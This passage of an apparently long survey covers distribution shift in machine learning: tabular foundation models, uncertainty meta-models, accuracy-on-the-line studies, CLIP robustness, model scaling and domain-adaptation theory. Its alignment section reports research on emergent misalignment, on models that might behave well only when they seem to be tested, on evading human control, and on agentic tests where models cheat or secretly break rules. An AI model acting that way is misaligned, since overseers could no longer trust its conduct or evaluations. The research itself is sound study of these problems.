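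Given a real table, it then predicts new labels in a single pass without changing its weights. Training pushes it towards the Bayesian prediction

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ,

where D is the labelled rows and φ is a process that might have generated them. Suppose only two processes are possible. Given the labelled rows, one has a probability of 75% and implies that a new patient has a 90% risk of a disease, while the other has a probability of 25% and implies a 30% risk. The prediction is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%.

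None of this prepares TabPFN for a shift, because the labelled and unlabelled rows in the standard synthetic tables come from the same process (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026, *When to Trust a PFN*). *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) adds a second causal model, which takes time as its input and alters some of the links in the first. In a synthetic table of loans, for example, the effect of interest rates on defaults might be 0.2 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 0.6 in the third. The network receives labelled rows from earlier periods and has to predict the labels of later ones, so it learns to extend such trends.

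Helli and colleagues trained it on about 31 million synthetic tables and tested it on eight synthetic and ten real datasets that change over time. On rows from later periods, the results compared with the best of the other methods were:

| Measure | Synthetic: best other | Synthetic: drift-resilient | Real: best other | Real: drift-resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
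| AUROC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains on synthetic data were large. On real data, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and calibration clearly improved, but the difference in AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks positive rows above negative ones, was within the margin of error. Accuracy was still nearly eight points below the network's 81.4% on rows from familiar periods. Helli and colleagues attribute the weaker results on real data partly to milder shifts and partly to changes too complex to extrapolate. They accept that their synthetic drift may not describe every real dataset.

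The mainstream versions of TabPFN have become more accurate without becoming especially robust. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models of this general kind, including four versions of TabPFN, on real data about loan repayment, voting and lead in children's blood, with a different shift in each. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060. Models that did better on in-distribution rows tended to do better on out-of-distribution rows, and none was consistently more robust than this pattern predicts.

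Worst-group accuracy has barely improved either. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN averaged 79.6% accuracy overall and 66.8% on the worst group across three datasets, while TabPFN-3.5 averaged 79.8% and 67.1%.

### A second network that writes weights

*GeneralizeFormer* (Ambekar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines meta-learning with a second model, a small transformer trained to generate some of an image classifier's weights anew for each batch of unlabelled test images. The transformer receives the original weights, the classifier's features for the new images, and gradients that indicate how to change each layer to make the classifier's predictions more confident. It outputs new weights for the final layer and for the normalisation layers, which rescale the features. The convolutional layers,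 which contain most of the weights, stay fixed.

To train the transformer, Ambekar and colleagues split the labelled domains much as MLDG does. The classifier learns from some of them, and the transformer learns to generate weights that work on another domain. The transformer starts from the original weights for every batch, so mistakes on one batch do not carry over to the next.

### A second model that judges the first

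A meta-model can also estimate when a classifier lacks the knowledge to answer. Suppose a classifier gives cow, camel and horse a probability of one third each. The photograph may show an animal too far away to identify, and the training data may contain many such photographs with all three labels. Or it may show a toaster, which the classifier has no basis for judging. The second case involves epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data or uncertainty about which model to use. More data could reduce it. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell the cases apart from the probabilities alone.

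A Dirichlet distribution can, because it describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. For three classes with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, the density is proportional to

π₁^(α₁ − 1) · π₂^(α₂ − 1) · π₃^(α₃ − 1).

The average probability of class c is α_c / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the three α values. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around that average. Epistemic uncertainty is often measured by mutual information, which is the entropy of the average probabilities minus the average entropy:

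MI = H(average π) − average of H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π_c · log π_c.

For cow, camel and horse, some examples are:

| α values | Average probabilities | Standard deviation for cow | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100, 100) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| (1, 1, 1) | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| (80, 10, 10) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| (8, 1, 1) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The values (100, 100, 100) suit the distant animal and (1, 1, 1) the toaster.

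Evidential networks produce a Dirichlet distribution themselves. Shen, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, instead get one from a finished classifier without changing it. Their meta-model reads the classifier's features at several layers, compresses each set, combines them and outputs the α values. It trains on the classifier's own training data, by maximising the average of

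ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − λ · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

The difference between the first two terms is the expected log-probability of the right class y (ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm). This difference rewards α values that concentrate on y. The last term pulls the distribution back towards the flat one in the second row of the table, with a strength set by λ.

Shen and colleagues measured how well mutual information separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They compared it with the entropy of the original classifier's probabilities and with LULA, another add-on, which also needs unfamiliar images for training. The AUROC scores, in per cent, were:

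| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Original classifier | LULA | Dirichlet meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86.4 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 89.0 | 92.8 | 95.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 87.5 | 90.0 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 76.2 | 84.2 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 80.1 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 79.7 | 78.5 | 85.5 |

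The meta-model greatly improved detection for CIFAR-10 and did almost as well with a tenth of the training data. For CIFAR-100 the results were uneven, and the gain on LSUN was within the margin of error. A simpler version attached only to the last layer scored 90.6 on house numbers, compared with 100.0 for the version that read several layers. This makes sense because the last layer keeps mainly what the classifier needs to choose a label, while earlier layers may still contain signs that an image is unusual.

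The meta-model does not correct predictions, and it was less useful for detecting wrong answers on familiar images. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.1% and 87.2% for the original classifiers. Its area under the precision-recall curve was higher than theirs.

### Moving activations back towards normal

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a meta-model that changes a network's internal state. Their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. They trained it on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model as it processed web text.

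During training, the program mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε,

and GLP learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. For example, if one number in the activation is 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the right prediction is −3. Going back from t = 0.5 to t = 0 then gives 0.5 + (−3)(−0.5) = 2, the original number.

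To correct a distorted activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal share of noise and use GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. GLP has learned only what ordinary activations look like, so the result tends to be more ordinary than the input. Adding more noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the original content.

The distortions in their experiments came from steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the output, for example by making it more positive or more focused on one topic. Strong steering tends to ruin the text. In one example, a model steered towards scientific testing methods repeated "the determination of the method for" over and over. After correction by GLP, it wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods. Across 500 such directions, GLP gave a better combination of fluency and on-topic content, as scored by another language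 model. Larger versions of GLP with more training worked better.

These tests do not show that GLP improves a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because the prompts were ordinary and the researchers produced the distortions themselves. The closest test of a shift applied a GLP trained on the base version of Llama to the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Replacing the model's activations with GLP's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.051 in the base version and 0.086 in the fine-tuned version, so GLP transferred to the fine-tuned version, but less accurately.

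There are also reasons to doubt that making activations more normal would help. An input may produce unusual activations because it is itself unusual, and moving them towards familiar ones could hide this and lead to a confident mistake. A model with normal activations may also behave badly. One of the steering directions made Llama express an "evil" character, and GLP strengthened that character at the same level of fluency. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag out-of-distribution activations, but leave this for future work.

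### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

Before fine-tuning a language model, a developer might also want to know how it will behave on unfamiliar prompts afterwards. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained models to predict this about their own behaviour. Putting some of the planned training examples in the prompt is simpler, but the model's answers to other questions then poorly predict how it will answer after fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment, for instance, appeared after fine-tuning but not when the same kind of examples were only in the prompt.

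The researchers therefore trained the model to make the shortcut more accurate. For example, they fine-tuned a copy on slightly harmful career advice and recorded its answers to questions about money. They then gave the original model some of the career examples in its prompt, followed by the same questions, and trained it to give the copy's answers. They trained it on all 2,500 pairs of a fine-tuning domain and a question domain from 50 of the 100 advice domains, and tested it on pairs that included at least one of the other 50.

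Another language model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the predicted scores with the real ones. A model with 4 billion parameters predicted the real scores better than every baseline, including the untrained shortcut, but a model with 0.5 billion parameters did not. The smaller model's failure is not very informative, because its answers hardly depended on which domain it had been fine-tuned on, so a baseline that ignored the domain was hard to beat.

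The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model with everyday preferences, where fine-tuning the model to name artist as its dream job made it more likely to choose creative activities for handling stress. But a person could guess most of these effects. To test the method on surprising effects, the researchers tried to reproduce several that others had reported in larger models, but could not do so in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method therefore remains untested on surprising effects, where it would be most useful.

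### When the simulation misses the real shift

*Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a newer set of table models, notes that a prior-fitted network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles the synthetic tables used to train it. Every other method in this section has a similar limitation. MLDG's pseudo-test domains have to differ from the training domains in roughly the way the real test domains will, and a meta-model is itself a network that can receive unfamiliar inputs.

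One response is to make the simulated shifts as varied as possible. Myren and colleagues tested this by changing how often each earthquake task appeared in training, so that groups of near-identical tasks no longer dominated. Accuracy fell on the simulated test tasks but rose on the real earthquakes, because the more varied selection happened to be less similar to the simulated test tasks and more similar to the real recordings. Variety therefore seems to have helped only where it made the training data more like the test data.

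The drift-resilient version of TabPFN gives a clearer example. Nguyen and colleagues retested it on 14 datasets with several kinds of shift. It lowered accuracy on unfamiliar data by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points on the datasets where the shift did real harm. Results were measurably worse on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. The test is harsh because the network learned about gradual change over time, while those three datasets involve changes in images, such as a new artistic style or background. But it shows that learning to handle one kind of shift can leave a network no better, or slightly worse, at handling others.

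Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should run a detector before any such adaptation. Their detector briefly retrains the last part of TabPFN to contradict its original predictions on a new batch of rows while still labelling a set of known rows correctly. These two goals conflict if the new rows are familiar. If the retrained model achieves both easily, the new rows are probably unlike the known ones, and the detector raises an alarm.

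The Dirichlet meta-model trains only on familiar images, and nothing in its training objective determines what it should output for unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues found that the usual rule for ending training worked badly, so they added noise to some held-out images, treated these as unfamiliar, and stopped when the meta-model was best at telling them from the clean ones. This stopping rule has a large effect even without a Dirichlet distribution. Retraining only the classifier's last layer with it raised detection of house numbers from 86.4 to 93.0. The simulated shift evidently does not have to match the real one closely, since house numbers and indoor scenes are not noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images. The weaker results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the benefit does not always carry over.

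The models that predict their own generalisation have similar limits. The 50 domains held back for testing were the same sort of domain as the others. In one test further from the training domains, the researchers fine-tuned a model to answer with the old German names, such as Danzig, of cities that are now in Poland or Russia. The fine-tuned model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as the one that behaves most aggressively. The predictor, trained on unrelated domains, answered Belgium and Montenegro.

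A developer could try to simulate shifts that resemble the real one, but this requires information about it. Myren and colleagues could measure the similarity between training and test tasks because they had the test tasks. A developer who had labelled examples from the new conditions could add them directly to the training data.

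## The view that broader data and better models close the gap

Adding labelled examples from new conditions to the training data makes those conditions familiar to the network. Supporters of broader data want to do this for so many sources and conditions that few inputs remain unfamiliar. They also expect general improvements in models to help, because networks that are more accurate on familiar inputs tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones too, even if they weren't designed to be robust.

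### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar inputs against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, after a probit transformation, which stretches the ends of the scale much as the logit does. On many datasets the points lay very close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs that the line accounts for:

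| Training data | Unfamiliar test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new collection made in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same categories, from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
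| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The models still lost accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, but by an amount predictable from their accuracy on familiar ones. Longer training, different settings and larger random samples of the same training data moved a model along the line relating the two accuracies, but did not change its effective robustness, which is its height above that line.

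A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs of two classes form round clouds centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and its inverse Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. Let the shift move the centre μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and multiply the spread by γ. Substituting these into the formula gives

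Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is nearly zero, leaving a line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar inputs would have about 82% on unfamiliar ones, and one with 95% would have about 88%.

The last term vanishes only if θ is unrelated to Δ. Pretraining on other data could give a network information about the shift and so lift it above the line, but in practice this happened only sometimes. Networks that Miller and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images became more accurate both in and out of distribution but stayed on the same line. On wildlife photographs, the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles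 help with new wildlife cameras but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

### What makes CLIP robust

OpenAI's CLIP was the first clear case of a model far above the line on several natural shifts. It learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, and it classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6.

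CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes separately:

- **Amount of data.** Earlier experiments with random samples, including those of Miller and colleagues, had already ruled this out.
- **Captions during training.** The team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It then trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP.
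- **Phrases used for classification.** Over a hundred experiments with different phrases and category names changed CLIP's accuracy. Some raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have done.
- **The contrastive loss**, which pulls matching pairs together. Several methods with such a loss gave little or no effective robustness when they learned from ImageNet.
- **The source of the images.** The team trained a network on 15 million YFCC images without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP-style training on YFCC. Its effective robustness was similar too.

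Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images explain almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use varied web images without labelling each one.

The experiments give stronger evidence that captions don't cause CLIP's robustness than that diverse data does. Fang and colleagues replaced one dataset with another, which changes much more than diversity. The YFCC networks were also less accurate than CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Shi and colleagues found that YFCC networks look more robust than ImageNet networks partly because the usual comparison uses ImageNet as the in-distribution test set. A pretrained network also loses effective robustness almost steadily as developers fine-tune it.

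### Where the line breaks

Under some shifts, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy do not fall along a line. Camelyon17 tests whether networks can find breast cancer in tissue images from a new hospital with different staining and scanners. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The fit was also poor (R² = 0.44) when Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, as their theory predicts.

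A downward slope would be worse for this view, because improving a model on familiar inputs would make it worse on unfamiliar ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such slopes on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten epochs, repeating this with ten further seeds. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one.

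The differences in accuracy on familiar hospitals were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracy on familiar hospitals, and as it increased, accuracy on the new hospital rose up to a point and then fell. When the team pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten epochs of retraining, the results formed a vertical band and the downward slopes were no longer visible. An earlier large study had reported a similar band and no trade-off, so it may have missed a trade-off because of the models it included.

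Four of five other datasets also showed some inverse relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. On Waterbirds, the training epoch with the highest familiar accuracy usually did not have the highest unfamiliar accuracy. Developers commonly keep the version of a network that scores best on held-out familiar data, so in such cases they would discard a more robust version.

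Shortcuts can cause this. A model that uses ground colour as well as shape to recognise cows can be more accurate on familiar photographs but less accurate when the cows stand on sand. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to reverse the slope.

### Groups hidden by the average

Accuracy on a whole test set can rise while accuracy on part of it falls. Suppose model A gets 70% right on ordinary images and 60% on unusual ones, while model B gets 90% and 40%. If 30% of the test images are unusual, A's overall accuracy is 67% and B's is 75%. B looks more robust, although it is much worse on the unusual images.

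Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups without defining them beforehand. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which unfamiliar images or comments each model classified correctly. A program then chose the subset of a given size on which accuracy had the most negative correlation with accuracy on familiar data. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower were:

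| Dataset | Unfamiliar test data | Size of subset | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | New hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Other demographic groups | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | One new hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17 | Another new hospital | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | Photographs from another collection | 800 | 30% |
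| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | New camera location | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the test images and −0.60 within the subset.

A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models they hadn't used to select it. The negative correlations remained, although they were weaker when the new models had a different architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on images that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. This check doesn't establish that the pattern would hold for new images.

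It is also hard to say what the images in a subset have in common. One group of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of all test X-rays. That difference is too small to define the subset, so a developer probably couldn't have found it by checking worst-group accuracy on the usual categories.

Vision-language models such as CLIP, used without further training, showed positive correlations on the same subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as evidence for broad data, because both halves of each dataset may have been unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data. Broad training has also not removed shortcuts entirely. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used GPT-4o to help find multiple-choice questions on which a misleading association leads such models to wrong answers. Because the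 questions were selected for these failures, they show that the failures exist but not how common they are.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

If cows stand on grass in 95% of the training photographs and 85% of the test photographs, ground colour remains a useful clue in both. A network that uses it may do better on both sets and lie on the line. Relying on ground colour would lower test accuracy only if the clue became misleading, for example because most of the cows in the test photographs stood on sand.

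Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, so the team considers them unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a shortcut much like the surgical ink on skin lesions. A network for detecting collapsed lungs learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss untreated patients.

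Defenders of the line can reply that a correlation that holds across many real datasets is useful, not spurious. If most cows in a network's inputs stand on grass, using the grass improves its average accuracy. This defence is fair when average accuracy is what matters, but it is little help to the patient without a chest tube. The proof shows that the line is not evidence that networks ignore shortcuts, but it doesn't establish how often shifts in real use will make those shortcuts harmful.

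### Larger models

Language models that score higher on familiar test data also tend to score higher on unfamiliar data, so *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes this effect before comparing results across unfamiliar test sets. But a model can improve on both kinds of data without narrowing the gap between its scores, and recent experiments on model size give mixed results.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, give theoretical support for this view by studying models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In their analysis, the largest shift a model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity allows twice the shift. To maintain its performance under a shift of size ρ, a model needs a number of extra examples proportional to ρ². Experiments on synthetic tasks matched these laws. Results from 21 real models with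 up to 7 billion parameters agreed only qualitatively, and models that were poor at learning from examples were not robust.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) added distracting text to the prompts of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, but most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion versions were nearly identical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split the same text into tokens in unusual ways. On a question-answering test, a 4-billion-parameter model lost 14.65% of its score and a 14-billion one lost 10.84%. But the larger model started from a much higher score (65.3 against 47.6), so both lost about seven points.

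The type of change matters more than these averages suggest. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted faults into step-by-step reasoning and scored how well models coped, from 0 to 1. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 0.194 for arithmetic errors, 0.065 for wrong unit conversions and only 0.006 for unnecessary extra steps. Small models already coped well with the extra steps, which left little room for improvement.

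For some changes, the gap grew with model size. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested models that use software tools. When the benchmark altered how the environment responded to an agent's actions, performance fell by 29.3% for Qwen3-8B and 37.7% for Qwen3-32B, although the larger model did better under normal conditions. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), placing text over an image changed a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model's answers on 25% of questions and a 32-billion-parameter model's answers on 39%. The larger model may have been affected more because it is better at reading the text. These figures include wrong answers that became right, so they do not measure lost accuracy.

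Results from standard image classifiers give little support to the idea that larger models alone close the gap. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that making these classifiers larger did not help under distribution shift on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On satellite images, only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped.

*Fragile Thoughts* included models with more than 500 billion parameters, but the other studies of language and vision-language models tested none above 32 billion, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models. Within the range these studies cover, larger models are usually more accurate under a shift, but whether the gap narrows depends on the shift and on whether the drop is measured in relative terms or in percentage points.

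### Broader data for alignment

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to a language model's conduct. Developers teach models to be helpful and harmless largely through chat requests and limited computer tasks. A more capable model may face very different decisions, such as whether to evade human control or how to use power it has unexpectedly gained. They propose generating many scenarios around such decisions and training the model to respond well. Developers would also vary details that should not affect the response, such as the setting and the length of the conversation, much as image augmentation varies the weather.

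This requires someone to foresee the important decisions and know the right responses. The scenarios may also look artificial, so a model could learn to behave well only when it seems to be in a test. Training that rewards a model for winning by any means could also counteract its training in restraint.

A deeper objection is that evidence about accuracy may not carry over to values. Faulty reasoning causes failures in almost every task. A program with a bug, for example, gives wrong results whatever it is for. A capable model can notice such failures and correct itself. But if training has taught a model to please people when it should help them, only the trainers' own feedback can identify this as a mistake, and the model has no obvious reason to correct it.

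One relatively cheap way to broaden the data is to add documents about how AI systems behave. Web text contains many stories of AI systems turning against people, and a model trained on it might learn to behave the same way. Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models choose misaligned actions more often, while training on documents about aligned AI made them do so less often.

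OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether this effect lasts through the later training of a reasoning model. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in which an AI chose the aligned action, another on 230,000 in which it chose the misaligned action, and the third on neither set. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and the later stages. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

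On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the versions ranked as expected, with those trained on aligned documents doing best and those trained on misaligned documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and smaller still on questions from a safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the training documents.

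The ranking disappeared on seven chat tests covering deception, blackmail, harmful advice and other behaviour. Scores with either kind of document were at least as high as with none. The two kinds had similar effects on five tests. The aligned documents did better on blackmail, but the misaligned ones did better on a test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that both kinds made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in the document acted.

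Even this benefit did not carry over to agentic tests, in which the models could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules. The three versions' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents did on both the chat and agentic tests, and it improved every chat score except the one for blackmail.

That improvement is evidence against the claim that only deliberate feedback on values improves alignment, because the reinforcement learning included no safety training. But the models may also have become better at recognising tests, and the experiment did not control for this.

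The result is evidence against this kind of document more than against broader alignment data. The documents were fictional accounts of an AI making a choice, whereas the proposal calls for training the model on its own decisions in many settings. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that adding the documents during pretraining might have had a more lasting effect.

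## The view that the network should learn different features or adapt after deployment

Some researchers want to change which features a network learns from the data it already has, and others want to keep updating the network on the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. Both approaches respond to the limits of collecting more training data. A hospital cannot collect images from a scanner that has not been built yet, and adding more photographs of cows on grass does not teach a network to ignore the grass. Learning theory gives conditions under which either approach can work.

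### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on unfamiliar inputs. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could return. For any h in H,

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ · d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term on the right is the error on familiar inputs. The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, the one in H with the lowest total error on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both, and training on familiar data offers little hope. The distance depends on how often two classifiers disagree:

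½ · d(P, Q) = max over h, h′ in H of |Pr_P(h ≠ h′) − Pr_Q(h ≠ h′)|.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier h*:

1. On unfamiliar inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_Q(h) ≤ err_Q(h*) + Pr_Q(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of the distance, Pr_Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ Pr_P(h ≠ h*) + ½ · d(P, Q).
3. On familiar inputs, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_P(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

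Adding these up gives the bound, with λ = err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*).

Suppose H contains the colour rule for cows and camels and a shape rule that is always right. The two rules disagree on 5% of the training photographs but on every photograph of a cow at the beach, so half the distance is at least 95%. Since the shape rule makes no errors, λ is zero. The bound for the colour rule is therefore at least 5% + 95% = 100%, which is its actual error at the beach. The shape rule's error there is zero, but its bound is still at least 95% because the distance is the same for every classifier in H.

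Developers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the distance. Using this estimate adds a term for sampling error to the bound, and the term grows with the complexity (VC dimension) of H. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled inputs from each source, the term is above 20, and anything above 1 makes the bound useless. For large networks, the theory is therefore a guide to what matters but gives no usable guarantee.

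### What unlabelled data cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that covariate shift, the assumption developers often make that the correct answer for each input stays the same, is not enough for adaptation to succeed, even if the method also receives unlabelled inputs from the new source. It is still not enough when combined with only a small distance between the two input distributions, or with only a small λ (the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on both sources). A small distance and a small λ together are enough.

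The first example uses points on a line and classifiers that pick a threshold, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The familiar points are at odd multiples of a tiny spacing and are all labelled 0, while the unfamiliar points are at even multiples and are all labelled 1. No point changes its label, and the two sets are so finely interleaved that the distance between them is close to zero. A classifier trained on the odd points nevertheless answers 0 everywhere and gets every even point wrong.

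No method could avoid this, because the learner would receive exactly the same data if the even points had the label 0 instead. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

Reweighting, a popular remedy, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 elsewhere, while the new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training of a classifier with a single threshold puts the threshold at 0.7, so the classifier predicts 0 for all the new inputs. Reweighting concentrates training on the familiar examples above 0.9, so the classifier predicts 1 instead. This raises accuracy on the new inputs from 0% to 100% if their label is 1, but does the reverse if their labels have changed to 0,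 and there is no way to tell from the data which case applies.

These are worst cases, and real shifts are often milder. But the theorems imply that every method below depends on some assumption about the shift that developers cannot fully check without labels from the new source.

### Making the sources look alike

One family of methods tries to shrink the distance term directly. The network receives labelled familiar inputs and unlabelled unfamiliar ones, and training minimises

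error on familiar inputs + weight · distance(features of familiar inputs, features of unfamiliar inputs).

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) applies this to networks that replace slow engineering simulations, such as the deformation of a metal slab as it passes between rollers. Engineers can easily list new slab thicknesses and temperatures, but simulating the results is slow, so unlabelled inputs are much easier to get than labels. The paper notes that the choice of settings, such as the weight in this formula, often matters more than the choice of method. Good settings are also hard to choose, because there are no labels from the new source to test them on.

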